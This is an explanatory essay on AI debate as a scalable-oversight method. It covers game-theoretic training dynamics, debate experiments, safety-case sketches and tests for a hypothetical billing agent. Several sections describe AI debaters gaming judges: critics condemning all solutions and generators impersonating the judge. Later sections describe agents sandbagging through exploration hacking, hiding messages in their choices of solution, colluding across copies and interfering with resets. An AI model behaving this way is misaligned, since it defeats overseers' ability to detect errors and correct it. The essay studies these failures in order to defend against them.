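R_T = max over x of Σ u(x, y_t) − Σ u(x_t, y_t)

where x_t and y_t are Alice's and Bob's strategies in round t, and u is Alice's payoff. Suppose they play 100 rounds of matching pennies and Bob chooses heads 60 times. By always choosing heads, Alice would have won 60 rounds and lost 40, for a total of 20. If she actually earned 5, her regret is 15, or 0.15 per round.

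If both players in a zero-sum game have low regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium. Suppose each player's regret is at most ε per round, and Alice earns g per round.

1. Because Alice's regret is low, no strategy of hers earns more than g + ε against Bob's average strategy.
2. Because Bob's regret is low, no strategy of his holds her below g − ε against her average strategy.
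3. So if both use their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching.

To play her average strategy, Alice picks a past round at random and plays as she did then. To do the same with trained debaters, the company would have to save versions of the model throughout training and draw one at random for each debate. The guarantee doesn't cover the latest version, which is the one a developer would normally use.

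### Why current play can keep cycling

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a large family of learning methods in which a player favours whatever would have earned the most so far, with a penalty that keeps it from committing to one choice too quickly. In their continuous-time version, average regret falls in proportion to 1/t, so average play approaches equilibrium fast. But if the game has an equilibrium in which both players randomise over all their strategies, actual play almost always keeps returning close to its starting point. Actual play can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomises in it.

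In matching pennies, let p be the probability that Alice chooses heads and q the probability that Bob does. When Bob favours heads, Alice moves towards heads to match him. Bob then moves towards tails, Alice follows, and Bob goes back to heads. Under multiplicative weights, a standard method in this family, the quantity p(1 − p)q(1 − q) never changes. It equals 0.04 if play starts at p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, but 0.0625 at the equilibrium, so play never reaches the equilibrium. Both probabilities swing between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, although each averages 0.5 over a full cycle.

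Irving and colleagues worried about a similar cycle in debate. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once neither lies, they forget how to expose lies, so one of them returns to lying and wins for a while.

A small invented game shows when this can happen. An honest debater can either check the opponent's claims or trust them. Checking takes up words that the debater could have used for its own case, so it slightly lowers the debater's payoff when the opponent is honest. The numbers are Alice's payoffs.

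| | Bob checks | Bob trusts | Bob lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice checks** | 0 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Alice trusts** | 0.1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| **Alice lies** | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Trusting earns the highest payoff when most debaters check, lying when most trust, and checking when most lie. The only equilibrium is to check 6/13 of the time, trust 6/13 and lie 1/13. It mixes all three strategies, so the theorem applies and training can cycle through them without settling. In the simpler example at the start, exposing lies didn't lower a debater's payoff, so honesty was the only equilibrium and training could settle there.

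### Pools of past opponents

One remedy is to train debaters against a pool of opponents saved at different stages of training. Irving and colleagues mention that the first version of AlphaGo used such a pool and later versions did not. They think a pool sometimes helps but is not guaranteed to work. The sepsis debaters that trained by self-play faced only one saved opponent at a time, a frozen copy that the researchers replaced at intervals.

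A pool helps in the invented game because it keeps some liars among the opponents. Let s be the share of debates against a saved liar, with all other opponents honest. Checking scores 1.2 more than trusting against a liar and 0.1 less against an honest opponent. Checking is therefore better on average when 1.2s > 0.1(1 − s), which means s > 1/13, or about 7.7%. With 10% liars, checking gains 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.03 per debate. Above the threshold, honest checking becomes the only equilibrium for the debaters in training.

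The company has to maintain that share of liars. If 10 of the first 100 saved versions lie and all later ones are honest, the liars' share falls to 1/13 when the pool reaches 130 versions, and checking is no longer worthwhile. The saved liars also repeat lies from earlier in training, so a new version may find a lie that training against the pool hasn't taught the others to expose.

Other researchers have looked for learning methods in which current play itself converges. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) cites a paper subtitled "Finding Equilibrium via Regularization". Matching pennies shows how regularisation can help. If the payoffs also reward each player for staying near even odds, p(1 − p)q(1 − q) grows until play settles at 0.5. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that play cycles whichever penalty the learning method itself uses, so the reward has to be part of the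 payoffs. Developers of language models often add a similar reward for staying close to the model's behaviour before training. In most games, however, a reward of constant strength also moves the point where play settles away from the true equilibrium, so a model that started out lying might still lie sometimes.

### Learning when there are too many statements to try

Matching pennies has two choices per player, but a debater can choose among an enormous number of statements. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether players can still achieve low regret. In their model, two players play T rounds. Each player has N possible statements, and every pair of statements gives each player a payoff between 0 and 1. Standard methods keep a score for every statement, which is impossible when N is the number of sentences in a language.

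Chen and colleagues therefore assume that each player has an *oracle*, a procedure that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has played so far. An exact oracle isn't enough, because a player who always gives the best reply to the past is predictable. In matching pennies, an opponent who knew this rule would win every round. A "smooth" oracle adds noise, and the player uses it as follows:

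1. For each statement, add up what it would have earned against the opponent's past play.
2. Add a random number to each total.
3. Play the statement with the highest result.

This older method, called follow-the-perturbed-leader, keeps expected regret to the order of

√(T ln N)

The regret depends on the number of statements, N, only through its logarithm. With 10,000 rounds and 2^100 possible statements, ln N is about 69, and the regret is about 833, or 0.08 per round, if we ignore constants. Chen and colleagues also give a new algorithm that limits *internal regret*, the gain from replacing every use of one particular statement with another. Limiting internal regret matters mainly in games that are not zero-sum.

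With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, 2^100 statements cover only sequences of about six words. For statements of 100 words, the same formula gives 0.34 per round after 10,000 rounds, which is a third of the range of payoffs. Bringing this down to 0.08 takes about 200,000 rounds, as many as the billing agent's training debates. The comparison with one fixed statement is also a weak test when every debate is about a different edit. A fairer comparison would be with the best fixed *way of arguing*, and there are far more of those. A language model also only approximates the oracle, and the theorem doesn't account for the errors in its replies.

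### The debate experiments with noise

Chen and colleagues then tested whether noise improves debates between language models. They randomly drew 100 questions from the easy part of QuALITY, the dataset that supplied the story questions in the earlier experiments. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge, but only the debaters could read the text. Each output could have at most 500 characters, and each debate could last up to five rounds. After each round, the judge gave feedback and a probability for each answer.

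In the control condition, the models always chose their most likely next word. The researchers added noise in three ways:

- Each debater saw the judge's probabilities with separate random errors, with a standard deviation of 0.2.
- The debaters chose their words partly at random, at a temperature setting of 0.8.
- The third condition combined both.

All three conditions raised the share of correct verdicts. The combination raised it most, and only its increase was statistically significant (p = 0.045, one-tailed), which is weak evidence when three conditions are compared. The combination also reduced the number of debates that ended without an answer (p = 0.035). The published transcripts give some reason to doubt the judge too. On one question about an article, it sided with Debater A in both the control and the first noise condition, although Debater A defended opposite answers in the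 two debates.

The experiment also doesn't test the theorem, because the noise affected single debates and nothing the models learned in one debate carried over to the next. At most, it suggests that some randomness keeps debaters from repeating themselves. In the control transcript, both debaters gave the same quotation again and again.

### Self-play with language models

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters over many debates. They first taught a small model, Llama 3 8B, to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, and then ran two rounds of self-play on harder QuALITY questions. At each of its turns, the debater in training wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. At the end of each branch, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gave its confidence in the debater's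 answer. Training made the debater more likely to give the speeches that led to higher confidence. The second round restarted from the model trained only by imitation and used data from both rounds, so the early debates kept some influence.

The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions, compared with 31% for the version before self-play. Judge accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points, although training did not reward the debaters for accurate verdicts. To find out why training a single consultant did not produce a similar gain, the researchers compared four methods, averaging over versions from different stages of training.

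| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the advantage comes from seeing evidence for both answers. Replying to the opponent adds little, since verdicts were equally accurate when each debater had only one turn and could not reply. Over training, the debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story. The increase in evidence is encouraging, but these results don't settle the worry about cycles, because debaters could have forgotten how to refute a lie without making the verdicts in this test much less accurate.

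In newer experiments, the model chooses its own answer and a critic attacks it. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters learned both roles on competition mathematics, with a weaker Llama model as judge. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, and they improved more than they did without a critic. But in the version with four turns, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. Sometimes it agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. These results come from one training run per method, but the same behaviour also appeared with a stronger judge, though more slowly.

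Answers can improve while verdicts get worse because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. The proposer still does better by being correct. Worse verdicts may be acceptable to a company that uses debate only in training, but they would be a serious failure for one that relies on them to approve the billing agent's edits. The researchers suggest penalising the critic when the proposer exposes a baseless objection, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

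Kenton and colleagues avoided most of this by limiting critics' word counts, though their judge didn't become more accurate. Without a critic, the generator learned to write comments that impersonated the judge. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. The generator's improvement closed 45% of the gap to training on verified answers, which reached 77.3%. Critics that did not learn alongside the generator brought no benefit in early trials, so a pool of fixed opponents may be a poor substitute for one that keeps learning. Early versions that allowed draws did no better, so a company that counts undecided debates as draws should check that its debaters still learn.

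It is less clear how much the critic gains from practice. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates training by generating several proposals and critiques and selecting the best. Kenton and colleagues report that critiques made the answers in that study more accurate, but that optimising the critic added little.

Training can also fail completely. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained prover-estimator debate on story questions and updated the estimator five times as often as the prover, in line with the theory. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or give uninformative answers. Guan and Hou conclude that training may be unable to find an equilibrium with good incentives even when one exists. Their models had only 1 billion parameters, and some estimators failed to state a valid probability even before training, so the result is weak evidence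 about stronger models.

Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycles. The win rate in self-play can't reveal them, because both sides change together, so the researchers matched saved versions against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The generator improved for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%. The researchers saw no clear cycles after that. But the opponents were only 5% of the training run apart, so the researchers could have missed a skill that faded slowly. The company could test its latest debaters against versions from the whole of training and against opponents told to lie, using questions with known answers. These tests would show whether debaters have forgotten how to expose lies, but not whether they are withholding good answers.

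## Limiting and testing errors over a whole deployment

Suppose a debate about one of the billing agent's actions ends in the wrong verdict 1% of the time. A run of 200 actions then contains 2 wrong verdicts on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that a run contains none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

The average of two holds however the errors are related, but the 13% depends on independence. The same error rate allows very different patterns.

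| How the wrong verdicts fall | Runs without any | Average number in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two in every run | 0% | 2 |
| Independently | 13% | 2.3 |
| All in one run out of 100, where every verdict is wrong | 99% | 200 |

A company that knows only its average error rate can't tell which of these rows is closest to its deployment. The last row is extreme, but something like it could happen if the agent moved to an unfamiliar kind of database and the judge misunderstood the database from the first action on.

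### Errors that judges share

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, separates random errors from systematic ones. The company can reduce a judge's random errors by asking her several times and taking the majority answer. This doesn't help if she always makes the same mistake about number formats, so the debate then has to reach its conclusion through different questions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, also warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight.

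Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured such errors directly in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each of 369 people judged one debate between language models about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a style designed to exploit a known bias, such as heavy jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. The researchers gave the style to the right side as often as to the wrong one. On average, it moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, and only 30% of the human judges could say which side that was. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only debates in which the style had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. They also told the debaters which style to use, so it remains open whether training would produce these styles.

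More judges help little if they all make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked one language model the same question several times and took a majority vote. Correlations between the errors ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. For the smallest model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Carro and colleagues likewise found no way of combining AI judges that significantly improved accuracy. Weighted voting among people did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. People on a panel may therefore share fewer errors than copies of a model do.

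Training can also make the remaining errors harder to find. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that optimising for human approval concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose 10% of the billing agent's edits are flawed and debate exposes nine flaws in ten. If training removes every kind of flaw that debate exposes, 1% of the edits will still be flawed, but the company's count of exposed flaws will fall to zero, just as it would if the agent had become perfect.

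### Letting a debater reject some judgements

Irving proposes a partial remedy for debates in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. The company assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but doesn't know which ones. Bob may then replace up to a fraction ε of her judgements with any answers he likes. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win only with an argument that holds even when that fraction of the judgements is wrong. Alice couldn't rely on the judge's opinion that decimal fractions are harmless, because Bob would replace it. To put the rule into practice, Irving would save a snapshot of Bob and ask it about each judgement separately, but the snapshot would have to work out a great deal in advance.

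The company also has to decide which questions the fraction covers. A judge may be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions about software, all of them about number formats. If trained debaters steer half their debates to those questions, her error rate rises to about 50%.

A commenter on the post also objects that nobody can measure ε on questions without known answers. The commenter adds that Bob could spend his whole allowance on the few judgements that matter in the present debate, since they are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, and then even a true claim would lose. A reply suggests that developers could sometimes estimate ε by paying for more careful answers. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. That would set the allowance by what keeps the system useful, which may be less than safety requires.

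### A safety case that tolerates some errors

Developers write a safety case to show, with evidence, why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at UK AISI examine what a safety case would need if it relied on debate. Their example is a research agent inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre.

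The argument has four main claims.

| Claim | What supports it, and what is missing |
|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game | Only weak evidence that ordinary training can find one, and no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking |
| At that equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases | A proof for the debate protocol, but no evidence yet that the arguments are stable or that human judgements are good enough |
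| The error rate stays low during deployment | Continued training, if the company sets it up correctly |
| At that error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm | An analysis of possible attacks, which has to show that harm takes many bad actions |

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. They call the lack of protection against exploration hacking a "major gap". They think exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching equilibrium, but describe this view as "mostly a hunch". They leave the evidence blank both for this view and for stability, the condition that small errors must not change the conclusion. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure.

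The third claim changes the 2018 plan, in which debates could stop once training ended. Here, every action during deployment is also debated, for example on whether it is the right next action, and the company retrains the models on the verdicts every k steps. The agent then can't gain by behaving well only until training ends. For the billing software, this means 200 debates per run for as long as the company uses the agent.

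*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment because they rarely address risks over a system's whole life in enough depth. Continued training partly answers this criticism. The company would also need regular evidence that the training is still happening as planned, and Buhl and colleagues suggest checks by outsiders.

### Why no single error may be catastrophic

Continued training corrects an error only after it has happened. The safety case therefore covers only *low-stakes* settings, where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let L be the largest loss from a single decision, T the number of decisions and ε the error rate that remains after training. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the total loss is then at most of the order of

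L k √T + L ε T

The first term covers errors made before retraining corrects them. It shrinks per decision as the deployment goes on, while the second term stays at L × ε. If no edit can cost more than 100 dollars and ε is 1%, the long-run limit is about 1 dollar per decision, or 200 dollars per run, ignoring constants. If a single edit could destroy records worth 10 million dollars, the limit would be 100,000 dollars per decision, which offers no protection.

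Buhl and colleagues also assume the worst case for the remaining errors, because a capable agent might choose where they fall, make each one as harmful as possible and combine them. The company therefore has to show that serious harm takes at least Z bad actions, and that a run is very unlikely to contain that many.

Suppose Z is 10 for the billing agent. With a 1% error rate and independent errors, a run of 200 actions contains ten or more bad actions about 0.004% of the time. If all errors fall in one run out of 100, as in the last row of the first table, this happens 1% of the time, which is 250 times as often. If the agent can coordinate its errors over ten runs, those runs together contain 20 bad actions on average, and at least ten in 99.5% of cases.

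This is why the data centre has to be reset between runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate copies might coordinate without contact because they are the same underlying system.

They add a stricter check for the final paper, which has to pass n separate debates. Suppose a false paper passes a single debate 10% of the time. It would pass five independent debates once in 100,000 cases. If the outcomes had a correlation of 0.7, which is typical of the better models in the voting experiment, it would pass all five about 5% of the time, according to the statistical model that Yang and colleagues use. Real debates about one paper would differ more than repeated votes do, so the true figure is probably between these two.

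For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues offer only early ideas. One is to debate many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them.

### Exploration hacking

Exploration hacking, in which debaters avoid certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them, can be hard to notice. A critic of the billing agent's edits might report most flaws but never those that widen the agent's access to the company's systems. Its win rate would still rise and then level off, much as it would at a true equilibrium.

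*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) showed experimentally that researchers can teach language models to resist reinforcement learning in this way, and that monitoring can detect simple forms of this resistance.

Buhl and colleagues list several ways to check that a model isn't passing up substantial reward:

- A second model could learn to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
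- Developers could draw many answers from a model they trust and take the best one. This gives a lower limit on what the trained model should be able to find.
- They could keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice already plays close to the best strategy, her score should hardly fall.

The last test works only if Bob makes full use of his extra training, so it would miss arguments that both debaters hold back. More exploration also helps only if the judge rewards the right things. If she is biased, it may just uncover more ways to mislead her.

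### Exploitable search

An agent could also cause harm without giving any wrong answers. Many tasks have several equally acceptable solutions, and the agent decides which one to use. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) describes two ways an agent could misuse this freedom.

The agent might pursue a hidden aim. In an example from UK AISI's research agenda, the agent always picks the design that makes a later attack easier.

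The agent might also use its choices to send information. If it can choose among four equally good versions of each action, each choice can carry two bits. Over 200 actions, that is 400 bits, enough for a 50-character message. A later copy could read the message in the finished code even if the company had deleted every transcript and note.

One remedy is to reward randomness, or entropy, in the agent's choices. An agent that chose each solution with a probability proportional to that solution's reward could not hide a message in its choices, but Pfau and Irving expect this ideal to be out of reach in most cases. An agent that only approximates it could vary the names of its variables and still make every important choice to suit itself.

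They propose a zero-sum game instead:

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that flags some outputs as "evil".
2. Alice produces an output for the task.
3. If Bob's rule doesn't flag it, Alice wins.
4. If the rule does flag it, Bob wins only if he can produce an unflagged output that scores about as well.

Suppose there are four equally good solutions and Alice picks one 70% of the time. Bob flags that one and wins 70% of the games. If she picks all four equally often, he wins only 25%, so she does best by choosing at random. Pfau and Irving would limit Bob to rules that a short prompt can express, to keep Alice from varying only trivial details.

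This gives a fairly weak guarantee. If every harmful output has a harmless one close to it with a similar reward, at least half of Alice's outputs will be harmless. One commenter objects that Bob could just as well flag the harmless outputs, which would push a well-behaved Alice into harmful ones. The reply is that most of Bob's rules would have nothing to do with safety, and that forced variety would make it hard for Alice to serve the same hidden aim across many tasks. According to the same reply, though, the game probably can't keep harmful outputs rare enough for high-stakes settings. It could also fail if Alice and Bob share a hidden aim and collude.

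Two alternatives also have drawbacks. The company could accept only solutions that a randomly chosen hash function, which turns text into a fixed number of bits, maps to all zeros. With 10 bits, the agent would need about 1,000 attempts per solution, and Pfau and Irving think real tasks could require 1,000 bits or more, which would take more attempts than any computer could make. The commenter who objected to the game would rather penalise the agent for departing from how a person would continue the work. That directly discourages strange choices, but it needs fresh examples from people and may limit the agent to human ability.

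The discussion also suggests an experiment in which researchers first train a model to write code with security flaws and then train it on the game. If the rate of flaws returned to normal, this would be good evidence for the method.

### Four tests for a working set-up

Suppose the company claims that 1% of its verdicts are wrong. Four tests could show that the claim is false or that it hides a larger problem.

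| Test | Origin | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the debaters' seats | Yang and colleagues reverse the order of answers; the 2% limit is derived | Clearly more than 2% of verdicts change |
| Compare runs with and without memory | Derived from the requirement that runs be isolated | With records, critics report fewer known flaws or the judge is right less often |
| Plant flaws spread over several steps | Bowkis and colleagues suggest hidden errors in research papers; the spread over steps is derived | Debate misses these flaws clearly more often than flaws in a single step |
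| Compare verdicts with later outcomes | Buhl and colleagues suggest checks against known answers; the check for clustering is derived | Outcomes contradict clearly more than 1% of verdicts, or the errors cluster in a few runs |

**Reversing the order.** The company holds the same debate twice and reverses the order of the debaters the second time. If the two verdicts on a yes-or-no question differ, exactly one is wrong. So if the verdict changes in a share f of debates, at least f/2 of all verdicts are wrong. An error rate of 1% therefore allows at most 2% to change. One of the stronger models that Yang and colleagues tested changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they reversed the order of two answers, so at least 7.35% of its verdicts were wrong. At that rate, a run of 200 actions would have about 15 wrong verdicts.

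People may be sensitive to order too. Liu and colleagues found that their judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each of their four stories used only one order, so the gap may come from the stories. The company can avoid this problem by showing judges each debate in both orders. Reaching the same verdict in both orders is still weak evidence that a judge is reliable, because she could be wrong both times.

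**Comparing memory.** The company restores saved states from old runs that contain known flaws, and debates each state four times: with records for both the debaters and the judge, for neither, for the debaters only, and for the judge only. If critics stop reporting flaws only when they have their records, they may be colluding. If the critics' reports stay the same but the judge's verdicts get worse when she has her records, the records are misleading her. This test would not detect copies that coordinate without memory.

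A variant tests for hidden messages by giving the next copy of the agent either the real code from an earlier run or a version that another model has rewritten to do the same thing. If the copy's behavior differs between the two by more than normal variation, the real code may contain information that the judge can't see.

The company could plant a flaw that is split across two actions. At action 30, the agent saves exchange rates in a file to make the software faster. At action 90, it removes a daily download of new rates that no other part of the code seems to use. Each edit is easy to defend, but together they make the software use old rates on every foreign invoice. The debaters must not know which runs contain planted flaws.

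To claim with 95% confidence that debate misses fewer than 1% of such flaws, the company must test debate on about 300 of them without a miss, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 5%. That result covers only the kinds of flaw that people thought to plant, and Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones.

**Checking outcomes.** A few months later, the company can compare the verdicts with how the software behaved. It should also try a sample of the rejected edits on a copy of the software, or it won't learn how often the judge blocked good work. For research agents, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished projects whose results are newer than the model's training data.

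The outcomes also show whether errors are independent. If they are, the number of wrong verdicts per run should have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.98 at a 1% error rate. If every error falls in one run out of 100, the mean is still 2 but the variance is 396. So if the variance is far above the mean, the company can't rely on calculations that assume independence. Some harm won't appear in these figures. Wrong totals show up on the next invoices, but a password that the agent copied into a log file does not, so the company has to search for such cases separately.
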